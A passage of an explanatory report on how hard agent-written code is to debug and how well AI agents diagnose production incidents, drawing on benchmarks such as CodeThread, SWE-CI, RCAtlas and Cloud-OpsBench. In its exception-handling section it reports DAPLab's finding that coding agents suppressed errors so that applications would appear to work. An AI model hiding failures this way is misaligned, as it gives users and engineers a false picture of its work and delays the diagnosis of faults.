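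The researchers checked how much that help mattered by giving GLM-5.2 two whole projects, each with ten known bugs. When it reviewed each project in one go, it fixed none of them. When it worked through all the files a few at a time, it fixed two bugs in one project and one in the other. Reviewing in small pieces evidently works better, but it still left 17 of the 20 bugs. Two projects and one model aren't enough for a firm estimate. Patel and colleagues report that the best score on a similar benchmark, SWE-Sweep by Lieret and colleagues, was even lower, at 9.5%.

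These scores are too harsh in one respect, because an agent fails the task if it fixes a different real bug in the same file instead of the recorded one. Li and colleagues therefore had each agent write tests to reproduce the bugs it claimed to have fixed. In 75% of tasks, Opus 4.8 backed every claim with a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new. This suggests that agents find useful things that nobody had recorded, but such a test proves only that the agent changed the program's behaviour, and the old behaviour might have been correct. Another language model judged whether each test matched the claimed bug, and no person who knew the project confirmed that the bugs were real.

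A bug report helps so much partly because it contains information that the code lacks. Code shows what a program does, and a defect is a difference between that and what somebody wants. A cache that ignores the country would be correct in a shop with one delivery charge for all of Europe, and an agent reading the file has to guess whether this is such a shop. Consistent with this, agents did best on faults in error handling, which often look wrong in any program, and worst on faults that depend on stored state and the order of events, where a reader has to know what should have happened earlier.

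All the recorded bugs in Active-SWE come from the histories of open-source projects, and the researchers did not specifically choose code that agents wrote. Active-SWE therefore measures how well agents search for faults in general, but does not show whether an agent is better or worse at finding faults in its own work.

### Extending code that an agent wrote

To diagnose or repair a fault, an agent has to work with the existing code. If code from agents is harder for other agents to work with, problems could accumulate even though each change passes its tests. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, June 2026) introduced an experiment called CodeThread to test this. Some of its authors also worked on Foresight-SWE.

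They started with tasks from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench. In each project, they deleted the code inside the functions that the task concerned, keeping only the functions' names and inputs, and had an agent write it again. This produced two versions, one written by people and one by an agent. Both passed the existing tests, and neither yet solved the benchmark's task. An agent then attempted the task once from each version. The task and its tests were identical, so any difference in success should come from the starting code, apart from luck.

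The table below gives the change in the success rate, in percentage points, when the agent started from agent-written code instead of human-written code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

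Agents did worse on agent-written code in twelve of the sixteen comparisons, better in three and the same in one. Some of these differences mean very little. Only 16 FeatBench tasks were usable for all four models, so one task changes a score by 6.25 percentage points, and Claude's gain there comes from one task. The SWE-Bench Multilingual rates are also consistent with a difference of one task for each model. SWE-Bench Pro provides the best evidence because it had far more tasks. Three of the four models did clearly worse there on agent-written code, while GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions.

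In the pooled results, there were 454 cases where an agent succeeded with one version of the code and failed with the other. The agent succeeded with the human-written version in 64.3% of these, or about 292 cases against 162. The researchers ran each case only once, and an agent can fail a task on one run and pass it on the next, so some of the 454 differences must be luck. But luck should favour each version about equally often, which would pull the split towards 50%, so it is unlikely to have produced a lead of 130 cases.

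The most informative difference between the two versions was how they handled bad input and errors. For example, suppose a function looks up the delivery tariff for a country. If the country is unknown, the human-written version raises an error, while the agent-written version returns an empty value. The tests use only known countries, so both versions pass. The next task is to show the message "we don't deliver there" whenever the lookup fails. If an agent writes code that shows the message when it catches an error, that code will work with the human-written function. It won't work with the agent-written one, which never raises the error. Returning an empty value instead of raising an error can also hide a failure from the people who later have to diagnose it.

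When the agent's version had changed input checks or error handling in such a way, the odds that only the human-written code led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). If the two outcomes had otherwise been equally likely, that would raise the human-written code's share from 50% to 65%. Standard measures of the starting code's complexity and length predicted almost nothing.

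This explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used a language model to examine the failures on agent-written code whose error handling had changed, and traced the failing test to that change in only 20.6% of them. In nearly all the others, they could not isolate the cause. Their full statistical model accounts for a small part of the variation in which version won.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The human-written code came from popular projects, where maintainers had reviewed it and users had tried it, while the agent's version was a single attempt that nobody reviewed. The agents may also have seen the human-written code during training, which would make it more familiar. And the experiment used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are older than the models in Foresight-SWE, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Still, a modest disadvantage at each step matters if agents keep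 building on one another's work. CodeThread stops after two steps, so it can't show whether the disadvantage grows.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents for longer, using 100 stretches of real development that averaged 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes). Agents had up to 20 rounds to bring the code from the start of each stretch up to the standard of the code at its end. In each round, one agent looked at the failing tests and wrote a short list of requirements, and another changed the code to meet them. The second agent started each round from the code it had left in the last one, so it had to work with the results of its earlier decisions.

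The researchers counted how often agents got through a whole task without breaking a test that had passed before. Most of the 20 models managed this in fewer than a quarter of tasks, and only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, managed it in more than half. The risk in any single round can still be small. If a task runs for all 20 rounds and each round has a 7% chance of breaking something, the chance of a clean run is 0.93²⁰, or 23%. At 3.4% a round, it is 50%. The researchers also didn't let the programming agent run tests, which an engineer or a normal coding agent would do before submitting anything. Agents in normal use should therefore break less, or at least notice sooner.

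Breakage tended to become more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, although for 11 models each breakage also tended to affect fewer tests. This could mean that the code was getting harder to change, but it could equally mean that agents did the easy work first, which is the explanation Chen and colleagues favour. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so the March 2026 figures will soon be out of date.

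They also compared the finished code with human code for the same tasks. Most models scored better than people on surface style, such as line length and naming, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that penalises complexity. A reviewer might find such code tidy but hard to follow. However, the index is the same kind of measure as those that failed to predict anything in CodeThread, so a poor score isn't good evidence that the next change will fail.

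### What happens to agent-written files in real projects

In open-source projects, people aren't constantly fixing agent-written code, though one might expect them to be if it were full of faults. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 agent-created files with 508 files that people had created in the same 100 projects at around the same time, and followed every file for at least six months.

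In the first month, agent-written files received about half as many changes as human-written files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month, and over the whole period agent-written files averaged about 3.0 changes each and human-written files 3.3. The gap in bug fixes was larger, as the researchers' automatic classifier counted 181 fixes to agent-written files, 36% fewer than the 284 to human-written files. The most common change to an agent-written file was a new feature.

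This is evidence from live projects, not artificial tasks, against the most pessimistic view of agent-written code. It does not show that the code had fewer faults, because a fix appears in the record only after somebody has found the fault. Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may rarely be used.

People made 83% of the later changes to agent-written files and 93% of the changes to human-written ones. The true share for agent-written files may be lower, because the researchers identified agents by account name and so counted agents' changes as human work when developers submitted them. Some of the files counted as human-written may also have come from agents, which would affect the comparison. The files date from December 2024 to July 2025, when agents were less capable and fewer teams would have trusted them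 with maintenance.

Six months is too short to learn much about technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create for whoever changes it later. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), published in September, is a plan to study this debt over many releases. The researchers intend to have agents solve problems that people solved before 2021 in established software projects, then compare how debt builds up in the two versions. Despite the title, they have no results yet. The plan relies on automated measures of code quality, so even if debt grows faster in the agents' versions, somebody will still need to test whether it makes later faults harder to find and repair.

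## What makes a failure possible to diagnose

How hard a fault is to find depends only partly on the surrounding code. Diagnosis also requires a visible symptom, a record that links the symptom to a place in the code, a way to reproduce the failure, and a statement of what the code should do. The web shop had all of these on Friday morning. The alert showed the symptom, the traces led to the cache, two carts were enough to reproduce the failure, and everyone knew that delivery to Norway has its own price.

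Nobody starts looking for a failure that shows no symptom, which is why some gift-card customers paid the wrong delivery charge for three days. If there is a symptom but no record linking it to the code, engineers have to suspect the whole system, as Microsoft's did while they pieced together data from different internal tools. Engineers who can't reproduce a failure can't test their theories about it, and they learn whether a repair worked only by waiting to see if the failure returns. If nobody knows what the code should do, an engineer can read the faulty line without recognising the fault.

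### A payment function that hides its errors

Suppose an agent writes the function that charges customers' cards at the web shop:

```
function take_payment(order):
    try:
        return provider.charge(order.card, order.total).status
    catch any error:
        return "pending"
```

An exception is the signal a program raises when it can't carry out an operation. If no code catches it, the program stops what it was doing. This function catches every exception and returns "pending", a status the shop already uses for bank transfers. The shop ships pending orders straight away, because transfers take a day and nearly always arrive.

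Then the payment provider updates its library, the code that shops use to contact the provider. The new version raises an exception for any saved card without a postcode, and about 30 of the shop's 1,000 daily orders use such a card. The function turns each exception into "pending", the customer sees a thank-you page, and the warehouse ships the goods without payment.

The logs contain a normal line for each of these orders. The metrics show no errors, and the only change is that pending orders rise from about 100 a day to 130, which could just mean that more people are paying by transfer. The traces do contain a clue, because the call to the provider is missing from them: the library raises the exception before making it. But an engineer has no reason to open one of these traces. Three weeks later the bookkeeper finds that the bank balance doesn't match the orders. By then the shop has given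 away goods worth €37,800, in 630 orders at €60 each. The function discarded the exception, which mentioned the missing postcode, so the team now has to work out what the unpaid orders have in common.

A better version treats a declined card as a normal event and everything else as a failure:

```
function take_payment(order, request_id):
    try:
        return provider.charge(order.card, order.total).status
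    catch CardDeclined:
        return "declined"
    catch any other error as cause:
        log_error("charge failed", request_id, order.id, cause)
        raise PaymentFailed(cause)

every night:
    if card_money_received < 99% of card_orders_shipped:
        alert("card orders shipped without payment")
```

Now the first affected customer sees an error message, and the shop keeps the goods. The log contains the original error and a request identifier, a code that the shop attaches to everything it records about one request. An engineer can use the identifier to find the matching trace, which shows that the request ended inside the payment library. The shop's general alert still doesn't go off, because 3.5% of checkouts are failing and its threshold is 5%. But the number of `PaymentFailed` errors, normally close to zero, jumps on the first day.

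The nightly comparison is for faults that raise no exception. If a later change marks some card orders as pending by mistake, there will be no error to log, but the money received will fall short of the value shipped. Even with the original function, this check would have limited the loss to about a day's worth of goods, or €1,800. It can't show where the fault is, but it doesn't require anyone to predict how the code might fail.

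A failure is also easier to diagnose when the new function passes on the original error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one live system that runs AI agents, describes a request that failed because a free quota had run out. The provider's reply gave this reason, but each layer of the system passed on less of it, until only a generic web error remained.

Catching every exception is sometimes right. If a list of recommended products fails to load, the page should leave the space empty and let the customer carry on shopping. The payment function does harm because it reports a failed charge as "pending", which is also the normal status of a bank transfer, so nobody can tell the two apart.

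### Checking a system's meaning while it runs

Silent failures are common even in mature software that people wrote. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examined 109 of them from nine widely used distributed systems. Silent failures made up 39% of the failures studied. The true share may be higher, since researchers can only study failures that somebody noticed.

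The web shop's nightly comparison is a run-time semantic check, which tests whether the system does what it is supposed to do, in this case ensure that card customers pay for what they receive. Writing such checks by hand takes an expert who knows the system's intended behavior. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes how to derive them from tests that developers have already written.

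One example comes from ZooKeeper, a program that helps the machines in a large system coordinate. A client can create a temporary record that should disappear when the client's session ends. ZooKeeper's developers tested this by creating a record called `/stest`, disconnecting, waiting, and confirming that the record was gone. In production, some temporary records still outlived their sessions because of a rare timing fault that the test never triggered.

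The researchers' tool, T2C, extracts the confirming step from the test, replaces the fixed name with a placeholder, and works out which operations have to come first. It then tries the resulting check in other situations and discards it if it doesn't hold. In production, the check waits until a real client has created a temporary record and disconnected, then fills in that record's name and confirms that the record is gone. The check doesn't repeat the test's steps, so it won't delete files or restart machines as some tests do.

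T2C produced 672 checks for four large systems. The checks caught 15 of 20 user-reported silent failures that the researchers reproduced, while the best of three alternatives caught five. Developers had written the tests behind the successful checks an average of 3.9 years before the failures, so the projects already contained the knowledge needed to catch them.

The checks reduced the amount of work the systems could handle by 4% on average and 9% at worst. Between 0.6% and 3.2% of checks raised a false alarm, which for ZooKeeper meant 403 false alarms in half an hour. Nearly all came from two tests, which a team would need to silence before anyone could rely on the alerts. T2C missed five failures because the tests either did not cover the behaviour or were too poor to convert. When the researchers wrote a suitable test for one of these failures, T2C caught it.

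In newer work, a language model does the conversion. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ZooKeeper function that lists a record's children. The existing test adds a child, removes it, and expects an empty list, so a broken function that always returns an empty list passes. A FlyCatcher check can catch this fault by keeping its own count of additions and removals and comparing the list with that count. Of the 334 checks FlyCatcher generated, 300 held up on tests the researchers had set aside, 2.6 times as many as with T2C. FlyCatcher's checks also caught 5.2 times as many deliberately inserted faults, though these may be easier to catch than real ones. A check costs about 60 cents to generate, but running the checks slowed one of the systems by up to 40%, which few companies would accept in production.

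Both methods assume that the tests express what developers wanted. This is reasonable for old, well-tested projects, but less so when an agent writes the code and then writes tests to match it. At the web shop, such a test might open the same cart twice and confirm that the delivery charge is the same. A check derived from it would require identical carts to have identical charges everywhere, so it would miss the defect and raise an alarm when a Norwegian customer paid the correct amount.

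Checks can also fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* reports that a program looked for the instructions for 67 checks in the wrong field of a settings file, so the checks ran empty code and passed for months. Nobody noticed until someone broke the system on purpose to test a new check, and that check passed too.

### What researchers have measured in agent-written code

Logging is the part of debuggability on which agents and people have been compared most directly. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,550 pull requests by agents and 3,276 by people in the same 81 open-source projects. Agents changed logging in 20.7% of their pull requests, and people in 23.4%. When agents added logs, they added more per line of code, mostly because their changes were shorter, and short changes contain more log statements per 1,000 lines whoever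 writes them. In changes of more than 2,500 lines, the two groups logged at almost the same rate.

Agents logged errors much as people did. But in about a quarter of the projects, a larger share of people's log messages described normal operation, such as "operation completed", and in about a third, people put more log statements inside loops. Those messages are useful when a failure raises no error, because an engineer can see which steps the program finished.

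The paper's more alarming claims are weaker than they look. Its finding that agents ignored 67% of requests to add or improve logging appears to come from only 15 task descriptions, ten of which the agents did not follow. Agents followed projects' standing instruction files even less often, but they may never have received those files. Ouatiti and colleagues also describe people as "silent janitors" who clean up agents' logging, but among pull requests that changed logging, somebody later revised it in 77% of the agents' and 82% of the people's. Agents don't seem to create extra work here, although they don't save any either. The researchers counted log statements and revisions, so their results can't show whether an engineer would find faults faster with agents' logs or with people's.

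The evidence on exception handling consists mostly of cases and counts. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and similar tools, and found that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors so that the application would appear to work. In a journal app, an agent used a placeholder instead of asking for the real key to a summary service. Every request failed, and users saw a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day" instead of a summary of their writing. In another case, the screen showed "Generating…" indefinitely while the error appeared in a developer console that most users never open. These are real examples of the payment function's defect, but DAPLab didn't have human programmers build the same applications, so the study can't show that people would have done better.

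*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counted 41,374 cases of overly broad exception handling in code that AI tools had committed, or 8.5% of all the problems it found. The habit is common, but we would need a matching count for people to show that agents do it more. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) compared models' code with human versions and rated 43.1% of the models' code as less robust. Missing error handling was one reason, though missing conditions were a bigger one. That study used short pieces of code from models that are now well out of date. The best recent comparison is still CodeThread, in which Patel and colleagues linked changes in error handling to later failures.

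Agents also leave much of their error handling untested. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), tests did not run 81% of the lines that agents added inside try-catch blocks in Python. In Java it was 86%, but of only 43 lines. Other kinds of Python code were poorly tested too, but error handling runs mainly when something has gone wrong, so an untested handler may run for the first time during an incident.

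Duplication makes repair harder. If the web shop had two functions that calculated delivery charges in the same wrong way, an engineer could fix one, see her test pass, and close the incident while the other kept failing. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents wrote more redundant code than people did, repeating existing behaviour in a different form. Reviewers didn't object, and were less negative about agents' pull requests than about people's. The problem may grow as agents' code accumulates. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that agents working among their own earlier code relied more on functions' names and inputs, and on general expectations, than on reading the existing code.

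It is less clear that agents overlook existing code more than people do as projects grow. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that reviewers increasingly had to point to code outside the change, both in agents' work and in people's. The evidence that this rise was steeper for agents was weak.

Size is easy to misread. The agents' changes in the logging study were typically less than half as long as people's, probably because developers gave agents smaller tasks. On the same task, agents' solutions tend to be longer than ones that reuse existing code, according to earlier work cited in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*

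Agents' code does better than people's on some measures. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five agents and from people, and found that maintainers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people. Agents' code was also less likely to contain signs of a security flaw. The results varied by vendor, so a finding about agents in general may not hold for the one a company uses. The data end in July 2025, so they describe older models.

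Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. According to the study, AI-generated code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in production as human-written code that colleagues have reviewed. Most of the teams surveyed said they often release AI-generated code without checking it line by line, so the difference may be due more to skipped review than to who wrote the code.

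### Recording a failure and running it again

A log contains only what somebody decided in advance to record, but a full recording of an execution lets an engineer investigate questions that arise later. Replaying a recording works because a program that receives the same inputs in the same order will do the same thing. A recorder such as rr, a free tool for Linux, saves what reaches the program from outside, including files, network messages and the time, along with the order in which the program's parallel tasks ran. It recreates everything else by running the program again. An engineer can stop the replay anywhere, inspect any value, and step backwards.

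This is most useful when the fault and the symptom are far apart. *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Ruby interpreter that crashed because it used an outdated cache entry. The fault was in a function in another file, which deleted a method but didn't clear the cache. That function had finished long before the crash, so it didn't appear in the crash report, and agents that could only read the report and the code got stuck. An agent using DebugHarness stopped the program just before the crash and saw that the bad value came from the cache. It then traced changes to that location backwards until it reached the function that should have cleared the cache.

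DebugHarness repaired about 90% of the 200 security flaws in a benchmark, while two earlier tools repaired 57.5% and 67.5%. The harness gave agents other debugging tools besides replay, as well as advice for each type of flaw, so replay doesn't explain the whole difference. Every task came with an input that caused the crash, so nobody had to work out how to reproduce it.

In production, a recorder has to be running before the failure happens, and this slows the software down. rr runs only one of a program's parallel tasks at a time, which would slow a busy server badly. Running tasks one at a time would probably also have hidden the lock contention behind Microsoft's outage, which appeared only when many processor cores competed for the same lock. A recording of the web shop's checkout would also contain customers' personal and payment details, which the shop would have to protect.

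One way to reduce the overhead of recording is to record less and have a language model estimate the rest. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (2025) tested this on real bugs in Java programs, where a debugging agent had to work back from a visible error to its cause. The agent succeeded in 89% of cases when the model filled in missing links between steps, up from 73%. However, some of those links are guesses, and a wrong one could misdirect the search.

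Replaying an action that an agent took on a live system is harder than replaying code that it wrote, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt and the data the agent used may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) addresses this by saving the result of every model call and tool call. Engineers can then run corrected code at chosen points and use the saved results everywhere else, which turns the incident into a repeatable test. In a very small study of six failures, the method reproduced all of them identically across 20 repetitions.

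### Knowing what the code should do

Suppose an engineer has perfect telemetry and a complete recording of the original payment function. She can see the exception, the "pending" status and the goods leaving the warehouse, but she still can't tell whether the function is wrong. The shop's owner might have decided to keep accepting orders whenever the payment provider had trouble, and to charge the cards later. In that case the function is correct, and the fault is that nobody built the part that makes the later charges. If she changes the function to refuse these orders, the next outage at the provider will stop all card sales.

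DAPLab gives a simpler example. A shop wants to take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent writes code that takes 10% off each item over $40. A customer who buys three $20 items should pay $54, but the code charges $60. A trace could show every step, and every step would look fine, since three times 20 is 60. Somebody has to know the discount rule to see that the price is wrong.

Code alone can't show what somebody wanted it to do, so an agent needs other evidence, such as the original request, a test that a person wrote from the rule the code should follow, or a note explaining the decision. Telemetry can't replace that evidence because it records only what happened.

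When an agent wrote the function, there may be no such evidence. The engineer who requested it may never have considered what should happen when a charge fails, and the reviewer may not have noticed that the agent had made that decision. The team then has to decide during the incident what the function should do.

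## How agents investigate incidents, and how often they are right

A company can hand an incident to an agent as soon as the alert goes off, before anyone has settled what the code should have done. The agent uses much the same telemetry as the on-call engineer to look for a component that could explain the symptoms, and returns either one component or a ranked list. Researchers have measured how often the agent's first choice is right. More recently, they have also checked whether the agent had collected enough evidence to justify its answer, which matters to the person who has to approve the repair.

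### A service that went quiet

Most of these experiments use microservice applications, which consist of many small programs, called services, that send each other requests. Kubernetes, the software that usually runs them, runs one or more copies of each service, called pods, and spreads them over several machines, called nodes. Services reach each other through fixed addresses, and Kubernetes finds the pods behind an address by matching labels. If the labels don't match, requests to that address fail even if the pods are healthy.

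*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in a demonstration shop where the address of the inventory service had no pods behind it. The cart service looks up stock there, so its calls began to fail. The logs were confusing because the cart service filled its own with errors, although nothing was wrong with it, while the inventory service raised none because no requests reached it.

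An agent investigating this case receives the period in which something went wrong, an earlier healthy period, a list of components that might be at fault, and the telemetry from both periods. It is not told what kind of fault to look for. One of the agents in the study could search the telemetry only by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. This agent, running on GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier OpenAI model, first looked up which tables existed, then counted failing calls by service. The counts alone pointed to the cart, which was the wrong service.

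The agent then searched the logs for error messages and found 1,291 lines in which the cart had failed to connect to inventory. If that was the problem, inventory should have stopped receiving requests, so the agent checked. Inventory had been handling about 1,450 requests a minute, but it handled 109 in the first 30 seconds of the failure and then none. After looking at inventory's own logs and its place among the other services, the agent named inventory as the cause at its 31st step. Google's handbook recommends this method to engineers.

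OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same model, needed only seven commands. It wrote a program that compared every component before and during the failure, then read the logs from the two minutes around the start of the failure. The logs showed that inventory worked until 01:59:22 and that the cart's connections failed from 01:59:23.

Agents designed specifically for diagnosis did worse. FoA chooses one of twelve written procedures according to the fault type. Its original designers supplied the fault type with the alert, but Bi and colleagues withheld it because it would have given away part of the answer, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to FoA. Without it, FoA labelled the problem a "microservice incident", got a general procedure with no step for reading logs, and identified the cart as the cause. Another agent, mABC, followed the chain of calls from the shop's front end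 and looked for failures among the calls each service had received. Inventory was receiving no calls, so mABC also stopped at the cart.

NSigma, a statistical method that uses no language model, ranks measurements by how far they rise above their normal level. Inventory's requests had fallen, so NSigma ranked that measurement 372nd out of 373.

The case shows that a fixed procedure can miss the decisive evidence, but not that it usually does. It comes from RCA-100, a dataset of chaos drills on which FoA scored higher overall than Codex (72% against 67%), though the comparison covered only 12 cases.

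### How often the first answer is right

The failure is one of 90 in RCAtlas, a benchmark that Bi and colleagues assembled in October 2026 from eight public datasets. They screened 542 cases and discarded those with contradictory answers, missing data or no visible evidence of the fault, among other problems. From the 348 that remained, they chose 90 that covered a wide range of systems and faults. Their main measure is PR@1, the share of cases in which the agent's first answer is a true root cause:

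PR@1 = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[∃ *g* ∈ *T*ᵢ : *r*ᵢ(*g*) = 1]

*N* is the number of cases, *T*ᵢ is the set of true causes in case *i*, and *r*ᵢ(*g*) is the position of cause *g* in the agent's list. The bracket equals 1 if a true cause comes first and 0 otherwise. An agent that puts a true cause first in 78 of the 90 cases scores 86.7%. Giving no answer counts as wrong, and naming one pod of a faulty service counts as naming the service.

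The table gives average scores on three mid-tier models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Method | How it investigates | PR@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model writes and runs its own analysis | 77% |
| SQL agent | The model writes its own database queries | 73% |
| One-shot | The model makes one call over evidence that a program selected | 65% |
| FoA | A program picks a written procedure to follow | 53% |
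| RCAgent | A main model works with expert sub-agents | 49% |
| RCA-Agent | One role directs and another writes code | 43% |
| NSigma | Statistics only | 39% |
| DecompRCA | A program picks the suspects and the model ranks them | 28% |
| mABC | Several roles follow the calls and vote | 16% |
| Random ranking | | 5% |

The three simple harnesses scored highest, at 65–77%, and the five published agents scored 16–53%. Seven methods that don't use a language model scored 6–39%, with NSigma the best of them. These averages don't all cover the same models. Codex did not run on Haiku, one of the weaker models, which raises its average slightly. It led the SQL agent by 4.4 points overall, but by 3.5 on the two models that both ran on. mABC did not run on DeepSeek's model, and one of its two runs answered only 47 of the 90 cases.

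Bi and colleagues think the simple harnesses do better because the model can decide what to read and how to compare it. In the published agents, the surrounding program makes between a tenth and all of the model calls at fixed points, regardless of what the model has found. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by removing the fixed steps from a published agent. Among the published agents, those with fewer fixed steps were not reliably more accurate.

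*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a separate experiment, which collected 5,000 investigations by running nine agent designs on 500 cases from TrainTicket, a demonstration train-booking system. Using the same model, three general-purpose agents that investigated freely found the faulty service in 78–80% of cases, while five agents built for diagnosis found it in 43–53%.

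A better model makes a large difference too. The simple harnesses in RCAtlas scored 74–87% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. (DeepSeek's model, the weakest of this upper group, is also the strongest of the three mid-tier models.) Moving from Luna to Sol raised Codex's score from 69% to 87%, while giving either model more time to reason added only two to four points. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's general ability would place it in the upper group, but it scored 58–74%, partly because it left many cases unfinished. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test Anthropic's Fable and Opus models or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the best current result may be higher. With only 90 cases, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about seven points, so small differences among the top scores could be due to chance.

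Sol with the SQL agent took 45 seconds and cost about eight cents per case, while the web shop's team spent a morning on its diagnosis. Sol was right 86% of the time in its first run. If an engineer can check an answer in two minutes, it makes sense to ask the agent first, even when it is wrong one time in seven.

Running an agent again can expose wrong answers, but this works less well with a stronger model. Bi and colleagues ran agents three times on each of two models, Luna and Sol. On Luna, Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%. Codex and the SQL agent each solved roughly a third of the cases in some runs but not others, so repeating an investigation with Luna would expose many of its mistakes. On Sol, only 7–8% of cases varied between runs. Repeated runs raised the share of cases solved at least once by only two to seven points. Most of Sol's remaining errors were in cases it got wrong every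 time, so getting the same answer twice from a strong model is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Right answers that the agent had not checked

An agent gets full marks on RCAtlas for naming the inventory service, even if it misidentifies the fault. That answer tells an engineer where to look but not what to repair. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to name both the faulty component and the type of fault, and also examines what the agent looked at before answering.

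They produced 754 faults in working copies of two demonstration systems, an online shop with 11 services and TrainTicket, which has 41. For each fault they saved the output of twelve diagnostic tools, so that every agent could investigate the same incident and check the output in any order. Eleven models tried the cases in a simple loop of up to 20 steps. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.1 had the best score on the shop, 0.78, and GPT-5 had the best on TrainTicket, 0.68. The average scores were 0.59 on the shop and 0.49 on TrainTicket.

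Annotators also listed the facts needed to establish each diagnosis, about three per case, and the ways an agent could find them. In one case, the address of the shop's shipping service was set to send requests to pods labelled `shipping_service`, but the pods' label was `shippingservice`. The agent saw this setting and saw that the address had no pods behind it. It correctly answered that the labels didn't match, but it never checked the label on the pods.

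GPT-5 named the right cause in 68% of cases on both the shop and TrainTicket, but often without complete evidence. This happened in 33.1% of all cases on the shop, nearly half of its right answers there, and in 29.4% on TrainTicket, more than two fifths of its right answers.

Wang and colleagues read 100 such investigations from three models to check whether the annotators had been too strict or had overlooked other good ways to reach the answer. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling log line or event without tracing it to its source. In another 22, the agent had guessed when the evidence was still consistent with more than one cause. In only five had the agent established the cause by a route the annotators had missed.

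During an incident, engineers often act on partial evidence, which is sensible when the action is easy to undo. But nobody knows at that point which answers are right, so missing evidence matters even when the answer turns out to be correct. GPT-5's published results imply that on the shop, it was right about 90% of the time when it had complete evidence and 54% of the time when it didn't. On TrainTicket, the figures were 96% and 49%. Some of this difference must come from easy cases, where evidence is plentiful and the answer obvious. Even so, an engineer could learn a lot about how far to trust an answer just by checking whether the evidence is complete.

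Missing evidence also makes the repair harder. In another case, the slower requests to the shop's product catalogue were taking four seconds instead of two milliseconds. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the code, but it never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. It could give this answer because the benchmark supplies a list of possible fault types that includes "artificial delay". Engineers have no such list in a real incident, and someone would still have to find the line causing the delay.

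Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness in how agents explain the spread of a failure. They asked each agent to draw the links along which the fault had travelled from one service to the next, and compared the drawing with one that people had checked. They scored each drawing by F1, which is twice the number of correct links divided by the total number of links in both drawings. If the true path has three links and the agent draws three but gets two right, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. No agent design averaged more than 0.67, even among investigations that named the right service. A better model raised the share of right answers by 11 percentage points but barely improved the drawings.

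How much evidence an agent collects depends partly on its harness. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in Codex and in their own simple loop, with the same limit of 50 tool calls. Codex collected complete evidence in 83% of cases on the shop and 81% on TrainTicket, compared with 68% and 38% for the loop, and it was right more often on both. It also used more computing, over twice as much on the shop. But Codex was right in only 67% of TrainTicket cases, so in at least 14% of cases there it collected complete evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion.

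### How investigations go wrong

Lu and colleagues read all 154 failed investigations by one of the better agent designs, 50 of them run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 on a Qwen model. The most common fault in Sonnet's failures was misreading which side of a call between services a measurement described. This fault appeared in 86% of Sonnet's failures and 62% of Qwen's. When a call fails, both the calling service and the one it called may record an error, and an agent that confuses the two will trace the failure in the wrong direction.

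Several of the other mistakes would have misled an agent in the inventory case. In 42% of Sonnet's failures and 33% of Qwen's, the agent trusted the most conspicuous problem too much, which is often an effect of the failure rather than its cause. In 30% of Sonnet's failures and 44% of Qwen's, it treated silence or missing data as a sign of health. In more than half of each model's failures, the agent claimed that a fault had passed from one service to another without checking the calls between them.

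Failed investigations also took longer. The agent built on Claude Code, for example, averaged 63 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 51 when it was right. Longer investigations probably include more hard cases, but an engineer could still reasonably treat an unusually long one as a mild warning that the agent's answer may be wrong.

Agents can also find fewer faults when the cause is further from the symptom. With the Qwen model, the Claude Code agent found 90% of faults when the failure had travelled over two links and 57% when it had travelled over five. ThinkDepth.ai, the design whose 154 failures the researchers read, showed a similar drop with Qwen but hardly any with Sonnet. The percentages for the longest paths are consistent with a sample of only 21 cases, so they are rough.

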